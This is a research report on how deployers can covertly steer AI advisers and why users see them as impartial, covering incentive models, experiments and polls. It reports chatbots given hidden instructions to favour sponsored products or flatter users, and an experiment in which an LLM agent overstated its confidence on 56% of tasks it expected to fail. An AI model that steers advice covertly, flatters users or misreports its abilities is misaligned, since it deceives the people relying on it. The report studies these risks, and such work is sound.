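# Perceived impartiality of AI advisers and covert steering by those who deploy them

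## What the claim says and what would test it

People ask AI chatbots which phone to buy, whether a symptom needs a doctor and which party has the better housing policy. Many seem to treat the reply as advice from a source with no stake in their decision. But the company behind the chatbot controls how it answers and may have a good deal to gain.

A user asks a chatbot which of two vacuum cleaners is better. The chatbot compares suction, noise and price and recommends model A. The company that runs the chatbot has given it a standing instruction to favour A, because A's maker pays for this, but the user cannot see the instruction. Every sentence in the reply may be true, since the chatbot can favour A just by choosing which facts to put first and which to leave out. The company could steer a comparison of two rent policies in the same way if it preferred one of them. *Just Ask for a Table*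 (2026) examines a similar case, in which a chatbot's hidden instructions contain a cue about sponsorship.

In this report, an AI adviser is any chatbot or assistant that people ask for information, recommendations or judgements. Current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that generates text. The deployer is whoever controls how the adviser answers, which may be the developer of the model, the owner of the service, or a company that builds a product on someone else's model. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and calls a firm that develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider". This report counts both as deployers because either can tilt an answer.

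Covert steering means deliberately tilting an adviser's answers towards the deployer's or a client's aim without telling users. A hidden rule alone does not qualify. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of an instruction that makes a chatbot add a disclaimer to its health answers. Users may never see the instruction, but it does not push them towards a purchase or an opinion that the company wants. A labelled advert does not qualify either, because it serves the company's aim openly.

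Perceived impartiality is the user's belief that the adviser has no stake in what the user concludes or chooses. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that users experience chatbots' output as neutral because chatbots are cheap, always available and apparently non-judgmental, and because there is no person on the other side. This argument is conceptual and does not establish how many people think this way, but it does show how the belief could mislead. A user may reason that because an LLM earns no commission, nobody profits from its answer, and so overlook the company that deploys it.

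### Where a deployer can tilt an answer

The earliest opportunity to steer a model's advice is during training, when the developer chooses the text it learns from and then rewards some kinds of answer over others. A preference the model acquires this way leaves no written instruction to find later, and users see only the finished model's answers.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives a chatbot, is easier to change, and users normally do not see it. As *Position is Power* explains, these instructions take precedence over what the user types, and some providers forbid their models to disclose them. Researchers have nonetheless reconstructed some system prompts from running products. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes them as mixing statements about identity and values with rules on safety and style. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which analyzed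 1,309 real system prompts, points out that users have no say in what they contain.

Many advisers also look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system scores the available documents for relevance and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, show how a payment could enter that score and so change which documents the model receives. The user may see links to the chosen sources, which may all be sound, but not to the ones that were left out. Similarly, when an adviser displays a ranked list of products, the user sees the order but not the rule behind it. With AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, the deployer can also decide which outside services the agent consults. If a travel agent of this kind queries one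 booking site but not its rival, it will not show the user the rival's offers.

Paid placement is the only point at which users may get a notice. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts are labelled, kept separate from the answer and do not influence it, and that answers "remain independent and unbiased". This describes open advertising, and it also invites users to see the adviser as impartial. Covert steering would begin if a payment changed the answer and nobody told the user. Qiu and Mei reviewed the public documentation of the main AI services in May 2026 and found no service that disclosed an auction for space inside the generated text. Such a review cannot show what companies do without documenting it.

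An answer can favour a product without mentioning it, which leaves the user no brand name to be suspicious of. Qiu and Mei give the example of a person who asks about tiredness and is told about vitamin deficiency instead of changes to daily habits, because a supplement manufacturer paid for that emphasis. They also describe answers that steer the user's next action, such as through a link or a follow-up question, and the gradual shaping of preferences over many conversations.

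### Slant, flattery and planted text

A model can give a one-sided answer without anyone having intended it. *From Bias to Positionality* distinguishes a model's intended behaviour from its enacted behaviour. Models show biases that their makers did not ask for, and they sometimes fail to follow principles that their makers wrote down. A one-sided answer is therefore poor evidence of covert steering, and because a deployer might try to steer a model and have little effect, a balanced answer does not rule out an attempt. Users can see the same answer whether or not the deployer meant to steer it, so the wording alone rarely proves covert steering.

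Flattery is easier to tell apart from covert steering. A flattering chatbot agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so it would give a supporter and an opponent of rent control different answers, whereas a steered chatbot would push both of them the same way. The distinction is less clear if a deployer uses flattery to win the user over, but the direction of the push is still a usable test.

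Outsiders can also bias an answer. Companies write web pages so that AI systems will pick them up and repeat them, a practice called generative engine optimization, and some people plant text meant to manipulate the model. The deployer may be a victim or merely careless. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes that platforms label answers whose sources carry commercial signals such as affiliate links. Qiu and Mei argue that the remedy should depend on who is responsible: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for a platform that favours its own products, and better security against outsiders. Covert steering covers the paid and self-serving cases if the deployer doesn't disclose them.

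### The payoff claim

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, write that a chatbot can build "a relationship of perceived impartiality and authority" with its user, and that commercial influence then works through this trust. Arguments of this sort tend to combine two separate claims. The first is that covert steering influences people more when they think the chatbot is impartial. The second is that they are also less likely to notice the steering.

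The payoff claim draws on the psychology of source credibility, the study of how an audience's view of a speaker changes the effect of the message. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, trace the idea to Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale, who in 1953 divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the ability to give valid information. Trustworthiness depends on the source's motive, particularly whether it wants to inform or to persuade for its own gain.

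Perceived impartiality is distinct from perceived competence and perceived honesty. A user may think that a shop's chatbot has perfect information about the catalogue but pushes the expensive items, or that a general chatbot is impartial but makes things up. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) treats bias and untrustworthiness as separate perceptions. This fits ordinary experience, since a proud parent may describe a child sincerely and still be a poor judge.

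Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, put the distinction between expertise and bias into a formula. Their participants judged the value of used cars from a standard list price and from the estimate of a person who had inspected the car, who might be a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neither. In the model that Birnbaum and Stegner came to favour, the judged value $R$ is a weighted average:

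$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w s + w_X (s_E + b)}{w_0 + w + w_X}$$

Here $s_0$ is the judge's initial impression, $s$ the list price and $s_E$ the inspector's estimate, and each has a weight. The inspector's weight, $w_X$, grows with expertise. The term $b$ is the judge's correction for the inspector's bias.

Some invented figures show how much a hidden interest is worth in this model. A car's list price is \$500, and a mechanic who is a friend of the seller values it at \$700. The buyer has no initial impression of the car and gives the list price and the mechanic's figure equal weight. A buyer who knows about the friendship first takes \$100 off the mechanic's figure, and so values the car at \$550. A buyer who thinks the mechanic is neutral makes no correction and values it at \$600, so the secret earns the seller \$50. If the buyer thinks the mechanic is more competent, and so gives the mechanic's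 figure three times the weight of the list price, the two values become \$575 and \$650, and the secret earns the seller \$75.

The comparison with chatbots is inexact. The car buyer knows which way a friend of the seller will lean, but a chatbot user who suspects that somebody has an interest may not know which product benefits, and so have no obvious way to correct for it. That user could only give the advice less weight, and would lose some good advice along with the bad.

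### The concealment claim

Persuasion knowledge is the useful idea for understanding whether people notice covert steering. It means a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how. Friestad and Wright introduced the term in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They proposed that people learn over time what advertisers and salespeople want and how they try to get it, and use that knowledge to cope. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems write in *The Washing Knowledge Model* that the target of a persuasion attempt draws on knowledge of the topic, of persuasion tactics and of the persuader, including the persuader's motives. They add, citing Campbell and Kirmani (2000), that people are less likely to use what they know about persuasion when the motive is hidden and the situation is mentally demanding.

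A chatbot that helps someone through a difficult choice could meet both parts of that condition. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI advisers, where users who thought of a commercial motive would be prompted to scrutinise the recommendation. Overheard talk is an older comparison. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan suggests that speakers can seem trustworthy when their audience does not realise the opinion is aimed at them. According to the concealment claim, perceived impartiality has a similar effect because the user has persuasion knowledge but sees no reason to use it.

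A rival explanation for any failure to notice covert steering is that users never see the answer they would have received without it, so even a suspicious user may have nothing to compare. If that is the main obstacle, people will miss the steering at much the same rate whatever they believe about the adviser. A low rate of noticing is therefore compatible with the concealment claim but does little to support it.

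People can also resist persuasion without noticing it. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, extend the model to people who are unaware of a persuasion attempt. According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary, they argue that such people may still respond based on broad beliefs about how media work. A user who assumes that every technology company is selling something might discount the vacuum cleaner advice and, if asked, report nothing odd about it. Another user might notice that the advice favours model A and buy it anyway. So a study that measures only choices or only noticing cannot establish the other.

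### The four-cell experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to a steered or an unsteered adviser, and lead half of each group to believe the adviser is impartial and the other half to believe it has an interest. The table gives invented figures for the share of users who choose model A in each of the four cells.

| | Users believe the adviser impartial | Users believe it has an interest |
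|---|---|---|
| Unsteered adviser | 50% | 40% |
| Steered adviser | 70% | 60% |

Steering adds 20 points in each column, so perceived impartiality has not made it stronger. The belief that somebody profits has only made people less likely to choose model A, with or without steering. A researcher who ran only the steered adviser would see 70% against 60% and might wrongly conclude that perceived impartiality had strengthened the steering. The payoff claim is true only if the steering effect is larger in the left-hand column. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a compatible way, as the difference between the probability that a product is recommended or chosen with the intervention and the probability without it.

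A test of whether users notice steering also needs all four cells, with trusting and suspicious users each given either a steered or an unsteered adviser. Suppose that half of the suspicious users of a steered adviser say it was biased, against a fifth of the trusting ones. If half of the suspicious users of the unsteered adviser said the same, the difference would not be good support for the concealment claim, because suspicion would have produced accusations without any skill at telling a biased answer from an unbiased one. The wording of the question matters too, because noticing errors is different from noticing steering. The questionnaire in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has a separate item for each, one on whether the adviser made errors and another on whether somebody had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer.

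Researchers can assign participants to a chatbot more easily than they can control what participants believe about it. They can tell participants that a company profits from their choice, but participants may not believe it, and the same message might lower their opinion of the adviser's competence. A careful study would measure perceived impartiality and perceived competence after the message and check that only perceived impartiality had changed.

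Most studies fill only some of the cells. The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues measures both choices and noticing and includes a group with a warning, but no group received the warning with a chatbot that was not trying to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. All three groups talked to the steered chatbot, so the unsteered row is empty. The left-hand column is also doubtful, because the researchers told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign for the policy, which gave even the people who saw no notice some reason to suspect a vested interest.

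## Formal models of a trusted adviser with a hidden interest

A mathematical model can give the expected result for each of the four cells of that experiment, at least for users who reason correctly from what they hear. Real users often don't, but the calculation shows how much a deployer could gain from trust even if nobody made a mistake, and how long a careful user would take to notice the steering.

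### One recommendation

A user must choose between options A and B, which are equally likely to be better. An honest adviser recommends the better option 80% of the time. A steering adviser always recommends A. The user cannot tell which type of adviser they have and believes it is honest with probability $q$, which represents perceived impartiality.

The adviser recommends A. If A really is best, the chance of this was $0.8q + (1-q)$, or $1 - 0.2q$, because an honest adviser would get it right 80% of the time and a steering one would recommend A anyway. If B is best, an honest adviser would recommend A only by mistake, so the chance was $0.2q + (1-q)$, or $1 - 0.8q$. The options started out equally likely, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the chance of an A recommendation when A is best by the sum of the two chances:

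$$P(\text{A is best} \mid \text{adviser recommends A}) = \frac{1 - 0.2q}{2 - q}$$

After a recommendation of A, a user who was 99% sure of the adviser's honesty should give A a probability of 0.79, one who was 90% sure should give it 0.75, and one who was 50% sure should give it 0.60. Only an honest adviser would recommend B, so a recommendation of B would leave A with a probability of 0.20 however sure the user was of the adviser's honesty beforehand.

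An honest adviser recommends A and B equally often, so for this adviser the table shows the user's belief that A is best, averaged over the two recommendations.

| | User 99% sure of honesty | User 50% sure of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Steering adviser | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Steering adds about 0.3 in the left column and 0.2 in the right column. The payoff claim is therefore true in this model, even though both users reason perfectly.

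The extra confidence benefits the deployer only if it changes what the user does. If A and B cost the same, even a very suspicious user will take A, since the recommendation still makes A slightly more likely to be best. If A costs more and the user wants to be 70% sure that A is best before paying the difference, the steering works only on users with a $q$ of at least 0.8.

### Noticing a pattern

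Suppose the user now asks about one product after another, where A is always the deployer's own brand, and never finds out which option was best. An honest adviser recommends A half the time and a steering adviser always does, so each further recommendation of A halves the odds that the adviser is honest. A user who starts at $q = 0.9$ has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and then 0.56. After four answers, this user should think steering more likely than not. A user who starts at 0.99, or 99 to 1, should reach the same conclusion after seven.

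Steering this crude would not last long against anyone who knew which brand to watch and kept count.

Learning how the choices turned out helps people judge whether an adviser is honest. An honest adviser recommends A in only a fifth of the cases where B is best, so a recommendation of A that proves wrong cuts the odds that the adviser is honest to a fifth of what they were. One that proves right cuts them only to four fifths. Without such feedback, people may not learn at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants came to rely less on the unreliable advisers only when they saw the correct answers afterwards.

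A more careful deployer would steer mildly. Suppose its adviser behaves like the honest one but changes one in ten B recommendations to A, so that it recommends A 55% of the time instead of 50%. The steering adviser is now only 1.1 times as likely as the honest one to recommend A, and 0.9 times as likely to recommend B, so a B recommendation no longer proves that the adviser is honest.

To add up evidence over many answers, it is easier to take natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is then the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Each A adds 0.095 nats of evidence for steering and each B takes away 0.105. If the adviser is in fact steering, the average answer therefore contributes

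$$0.55 \times 0.095 - 0.45 \times 0.105 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats.}$$

A user who starts at odds of 9 to 1 needs 2.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 9, to reach even odds, which takes about 440 answers at 0.005 nats each. A user who starts at 99 to 1 needs 4.6 nats, or about 920 answers. These are averages, and single answers swing the odds by far more than 0.005 nats, so some users would reach even odds much sooner and others much later. Learning which option was best each time would roughly halve both numbers. An auditor could put that many questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, but few people will ever ask one for 440 product recommendations, and fewer still would keep a record of the answers.

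A patient deployer diverts more answers in total by steering less. If the adviser overrides a share $t$ of the B answers, the share of A recommendations rises by $t/2$, but the evidence per answer is only about $t^2/2$, because the surplus of A answers and the weight of each one as evidence both shrink in proportion to $t$. A deployer that overrides one B in twenty instead of one in ten gains half as much per answer, but the user who starts at 0.9 now needs about 1,760 answers. Over that time the deployer diverts 44 answers, compared with 22 when it overrides one in ten.

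For users who reason well, the payoff claim matters less as the steering gets milder, because most of the advice is still good. Even a user who knew for certain that the adviser replaced one in ten B recommendations with A should give a recommended A a probability of 0.75, against 0.80 for a user certain that the adviser was honest. The concealment claim does not weaken in the same way. However mild the steering, a user who starts with a 0.99 probability that the adviser is honest takes about twice as long to become suspicious as one who starts at 0.9.

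### When the user knows about the interest

In the models so far, the user is unsure whether the adviser has an interest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies advice from someone whose interest the user knows. The adviser knows some quantity, such as how good a product is, and sends the user a message about it. Economists call this cheap talk, because the message takes no effort or money to send and commits nobody to anything. The paper shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the quantity falls in.

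*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the exact ranges that a biased adviser can credibly report for a score between 0 and 1. If the adviser wants the user to act on a score 0.12 higher than the true one, it can credibly report only whether the score is above or below 0.26. The user then acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. The cut-off is 0.26 because an adviser that sees this score wants the user to act on 0.38, which is halfway between the two. With a bias of only 0.01, the adviser can credibly report which of seven ranges the score falls in.

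The user in this model knows about the adviser's bias and is not misled on average, but the bias makes the advice vaguer, which leaves both sides worse off. If the user instead believes the bias is zero, the same adviser can add 0.12 to almost every score, and the user will act on the inflated figure. The adviser's whole gain in this case comes from the user's mistaken belief.

*Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk is a better starting point for LLM advisers than Bayesian persuasion, because these advisers usually answer after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. In Bayesian persuasion models, the sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal before it learns the facts. A deployer might try to avoid vagueness by fixing such a rule in a system prompt, but users who can't read the prompt have no reason to treat it as a commitment.

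*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) compares hidden and visible rules for ordering products on a platform that sells two products and earns more from one of them. The platform knows which product suits the customer and decides which one she sees first. Looking at the other takes her time and effort. When the rule is hidden, the platform does best if customers believe it follows a norm against using their data to customise the order. They then infer nothing from the order, so the platform can always put the more profitable product first without making anyone suspicious. It can even do this while following the norm, since showing everybody the same product first requires no customer data. If customers instead treat being shown first as a bad sign about a product, the platform earns less and may even have to lead with the less profitable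 one.

Publishing the rule does not always help the customer in this model. When she has moderate expectations of the profitable product, the platform makes prominence a sign of a good match, and she benefits. When her expectations are low, the platform makes prominence a sign of a bad match. Customers who can easily look further then do so, but those who can't are left with a product that probably doesn't suit them. If the platform can also send separate recommendations under a published rule, it goes back to always putting the profitable product first, and the customer is no better off than with a hidden rule.

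A user who assumes impartiality can also go wrong within a single conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the examples an AI offers are a fair sample of the world. The AI picks examples that fit the user's own hypothesis, so the user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. The same argument applies if the AI picks points that favour the deployer's product. Suppose it lists five true points for that product, A, and the user treats each as independent evidence favouring A by 4 to 1. Together they favour A by more than 1,000 to 1. If the AI could have found five equally good points for a rival product, B, the list gives the user no reason to prefer A.

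### Building credibility and spending it

An adviser can also earn trust through repeated advice. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and the paper describes when it is advantageous to exploit that credibility. An adviser with hostile motives may therefore tell the truth for some time so that people believe it later. This makes a good record weaker evidence of good motives than it looks, since an adviser waiting to steer people would have built one too.

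In Sobel's model the adviser knows the truth, so a false report exposes the adviser once the facts come out. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) instead considers company insiders and financial gurus whose information is imperfect. A bad tip might then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Chatbots also make many honest mistakes, so their users resemble the gurus' followers more than the people advised in Sobel's model.

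*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) examines how concern for reputation affects both honest and biased advisers. In the model, the adviser gives advice twice, and the user sees after the first round which option was right. The formula in the worked example is Morris's result for the last round, when the adviser no longer has a reason to protect their reputation. In the first round, a biased adviser has some reason to recommend B occasionally. Recommending A always lowers an adviser's reputation, even if A turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend it more often.

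How far this restrains the biased adviser depends on its reputation. In one case Morris works out, the adviser cares ten times as much about the later decision as about the current one. It still lies most of the time when its reputation is very high or very low, because a single report will hardly change the user's opinion of it. It tells the truth more often, to build up trust, only when its reputation is between those extremes. If it cares equally about both decisions, it lies every time.

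Even an honest adviser with good evidence for A may recommend B to avoid looking biased toward A. A company's chatbot, for example, could recommend a rival's inferior product over the company's own. If future rounds matter enough, the user learns nothing from either honest or biased advisers. Morris weighs this loss against two benefits: biased advisers recommend their favored option less often, and users learn which advisers are biased. He finds that the net effect can be positive or negative. These results depend on users knowing which option a biased adviser would favor.

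In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) find a different distortion in a model of news outlets that want to seem competent. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that B is true rather than A. The reader would expect a source that is right 80% of the time to report B in 74% of cases, and a source that guesses to report it in 50%. A report of A therefore roughly halves the reader's odds that the source is competent, even if the report is correct. Outlets respond by slanting their reports towards what readers already believe. They do this less when readers later get independent evidence of the truth, and competition between outlets can also reduce it. The same incentive encourages a chatbot's deployer to have it flatter users, and steering damages the adviser's reputation least when it pushes users the way they already lean.

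### What a trusted deployer has to lose

These models also supply the best argument against worrying about covert steering, which is that sensible users expect some of it. Suppose one adviser in ten steers completely and users know this, so they start at $q = 0.9$. They hear A 55% of the time and then give A a probability of 0.75, and they hear B 45% of the time and then give A a probability of 0.20. The average is 0.50, which is what they believed before asking. Morris makes the general point that reputational incentives can deprive the user of information but cannot bias the decision on average. The steering advisers gain influence only because the honest ones lose it, since users also trust honest recommendations of A less. Honest deployers therefore have good reason to prove their honesty and to expose rivals that steer.

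In Chung and Harbaugh's laboratory test of a cheap-talk model of this kind, decision makers partly discounted biased recommendations, and most participants were somewhat reluctant to lie. They conclude that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily ensure unbiased advice.

The discount protects users as a group only if their suspicions are roughly accurate. If half of all advisers steer but users are 99% sure that theirs is honest, their average belief in A rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

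Even where users are too trusting, the risk of being found out could deter a deployer from covert steering. In an invented example, a deployer earns \$5 a month from each user, and covert steering would add \$1. If the deployer discounts future income at 1% a month, a loyal user is worth \$500. If exposure would drive all users away, steering is profitable only if the chance of exposure in any month is below 1 in 500. A more trusted deployer probably earns more from each user and so has more to lose. A deployer whose chatbot serves millions of people under the same instructions could also lose them all through a single leak.

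The deterrent is much weaker if users cannot or will not leave. If four in five would stay after a scandal, perhaps because their files and work are tied to the service, exposure costs \$100 per user instead of \$500, and steering is profitable whenever the monthly risk of exposure is below 1 in 100. A deployer that expects to be sold or to run out of money soon will also take bigger risks, because it cares less about the later months.

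Deployers can also choose how far to tilt the answers. If the only way to catch them is to notice a pattern in the answers, halving the tilt halves the extra income but cuts the risk of exposure to about a quarter. A small enough tilt is then always worth the risk, so the threat to the deployer's reputation makes steering milder but doesn't stop it. A leaked system prompt, however, exposes a mild instruction as surely as a strong one, so if leaks are likely enough, even a small tilt stops being worthwhile.

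### When trust protects the adviser

The reputation argument assumes that users will trust an adviser less after it gives bad advice. In the worked example, an adviser recommends A and the user finds out that B was better. A user who was 50% sure the adviser was honest should now be only 17% sure, and one who was 90% sure should be 64% sure. But a user who was 99% sure should still be 95% sure, and will probably attribute the error to bad luck.

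In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is that it can do a task. The user then either pays the agent a fee, which it keeps even if it fails, or does the task herself. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only if she hires it. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would see each failure as an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate without penalty.

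How much a dishonest agent exaggerates depends on what one failure would do to its reputation. They work this out for a user who hires the agent only when it reports high confidence:

| Reputation | Effect on the user's trust | When the agent exaggerates on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Survives a failure | Always, however patient the agent is |
| Fragile | Survives a success but not a failure | If the current fee is worth more to it than the next one multiplied by the chance of failing |
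| Exposed | Lost after a confident report, whether the task succeeds or fails | If the current fee is worth more to it than the next one |

For a given belief about the agent's ability, more trust in its honesty moves the agent up the table. Contrary to the reputation argument, then, reputation is the weakest deterrent when trust is highest. Arghal and colleagues' agent inflates its own confidence rather than promoting a client's product, but a steered recommendation that disappoints can pass for an honest mistake in the same way.

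They also put an LLM in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how likely the user was to hire it and how secure its reputation was. They calculate that a user who took such reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from hiring an honest agent. A user who fully understood how the agent reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

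A platform can also gain by making bad advice harder to spot. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale and runs the ratings that buyers rely on. Its revenue rises when buyers find it harder to tell good sellers from bad, because bad sellers pay commission too. If the ratings become very inaccurate, fewer good sellers remain and buyers eventually lose trust altogether, but a platform that stops short of that point can keep inflating its ratings.

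A second opinion has an uncertain effect on an adviser's incentives. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers an adviser whose clients may also consult a personal AI. If the adviser cannot change its recommendation and can only invest in being trusted, the effect of wider AI use depends on when trust in the adviser affects the client's decision. The investment becomes more worthwhile if trust matters only when the client also asks the AI, and less worthwhile if it matters only when the client doesn't.

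All these models also attach a reputation to a particular adviser or platform, which can lose it by behaving badly. Perceived impartiality may instead be shared among advisers. If chatbots in general seem neutral, as Bertina and Shakeri argue, a new deployer benefits from that belief without having earned it. If that deployer is caught steering users, people will lose some trust in chatbots generally, including those of its competitors.

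## Surveys: do people think AI advisers are impartial?

Most opinion polls show that people distrust AI, but they are limited evidence about whether people see chatbots as neutral. Pollsters usually ask whether AI is accurate and rarely ask whether it, or the company behind it, has a stake in what people decide.

### Polls that show distrust

Noble Predictive Insights came closest to asking this when it surveyed 2,585 American voters on June 1–4, 2026, about how far they trusted AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 29% answered "not very much" and 28% "not at all". Distrust was more common among people over 65 (64%) than among those under 30 (54%). About 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents said they trusted AI. The article says these people trust it "a great deal", but the figures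 probably include a milder answer, because at most 43% of the whole sample expressed any trust.

The question combines accuracy with lack of bias, so the share who doubt AI's impartiality could be well below 57%.

Other American polls cover only reliability. In November 2025, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how much they trust the information provided by AI "in general". NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that 5% had a lot of trust, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) shows a similar level of distrust among 1,036 adults polled in July and August 2026. In that poll, 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, compared with 50% who had little or no trust in the earlier poll. Only 9% were extremely or very confident, far fewer than the 50% with at least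 some trust in the earlier poll, mainly because the 9% leaves out people in the middle.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which about half said they never use chatbots. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026) listed five possible reasons for these non-users to consider, none of which concerned bias or hidden motives. Among non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information. In response to a separate question, 59% of all adults said they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but someone can hold that view without suspecting that a company has tampered with a particular product comparison.

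Voters do not seem to give AI much credit for having no obvious stake in elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research poll that asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves give more accurate information about political candidates. Although candidates have an obvious reason to flatter themselves, 36% of voters chose them and only 14% chose AI. Another 14% rated the two equally, and 36% said neither was accurate. Some voters may have chosen the candidates because they thought candidates know their own positions best.

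Distrust is also common outside the United States. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half of 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 were unwilling to trust AI. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies were more trusting than those in advanced ones, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time.

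### Users who call chatbots neutral

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 26 people in India and 27 in the United States who followed the news and used a chatbot at least weekly. Some worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots less biased than other sources (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, *Action, Ease & Personalization*, 2026). One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot be biased. Several others considered them unbiased because they draw on news sources with different points of view. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library".

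These beliefs concern the machine and its sources. Interviewees only occasionally mentioned the company, as when one called chatbots a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. Overlooking the company is what we would expect from Bertina and Shakeri's argument, though 53 interviews cannot show how common it is.

CNTI's interviews do not show that a majority of AI users in the two countries believe chatbots are unbiased, although the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, wrote that they indicated this. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and did not report how many held each view. The researchers also acknowledge, in CNTI's *About This Study*, that their own affinity for journalism may have coloured the interviews.

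People can also call an answer objective when it isn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on flattery with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who used the flattering version were afterwards more convinced that they had been in the right. Some described it as "objective", "fair" or "free from bias", and people who had used the other version made such remarks about as often.

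Both chatbots in that experiment gave predetermined verdicts, so the similar rate of praise suggests that users could not tell a predetermined judgement from an independent one. This praise is weaker evidence about perceived impartiality as a whole, because it came from open-ended comments and nobody asked participants whether the chatbot or its owner had a stake. Participants did rate the AI's truthfulness and integrity in the trust questionnaire, and these "moral trust" ratings were 9% higher for the flattering version.

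The largest figure in favour of AI's neutrality is from Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), in which 54% of respondents worldwide trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, and 45% trusted people not to. The full wording, which appears in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), concerns bias "toward any group of people", so it does not cover an AI that treats all groups alike but steers everyone towards a sponsor's product. Agreement also varies by country. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 40% in New Zealand trust AI to be free from bias.

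### Perceived slant by party

Americans readily see a political slant in LLMs' answers when researchers ask them to look for one. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 unnamed LLMs on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant head-to-head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

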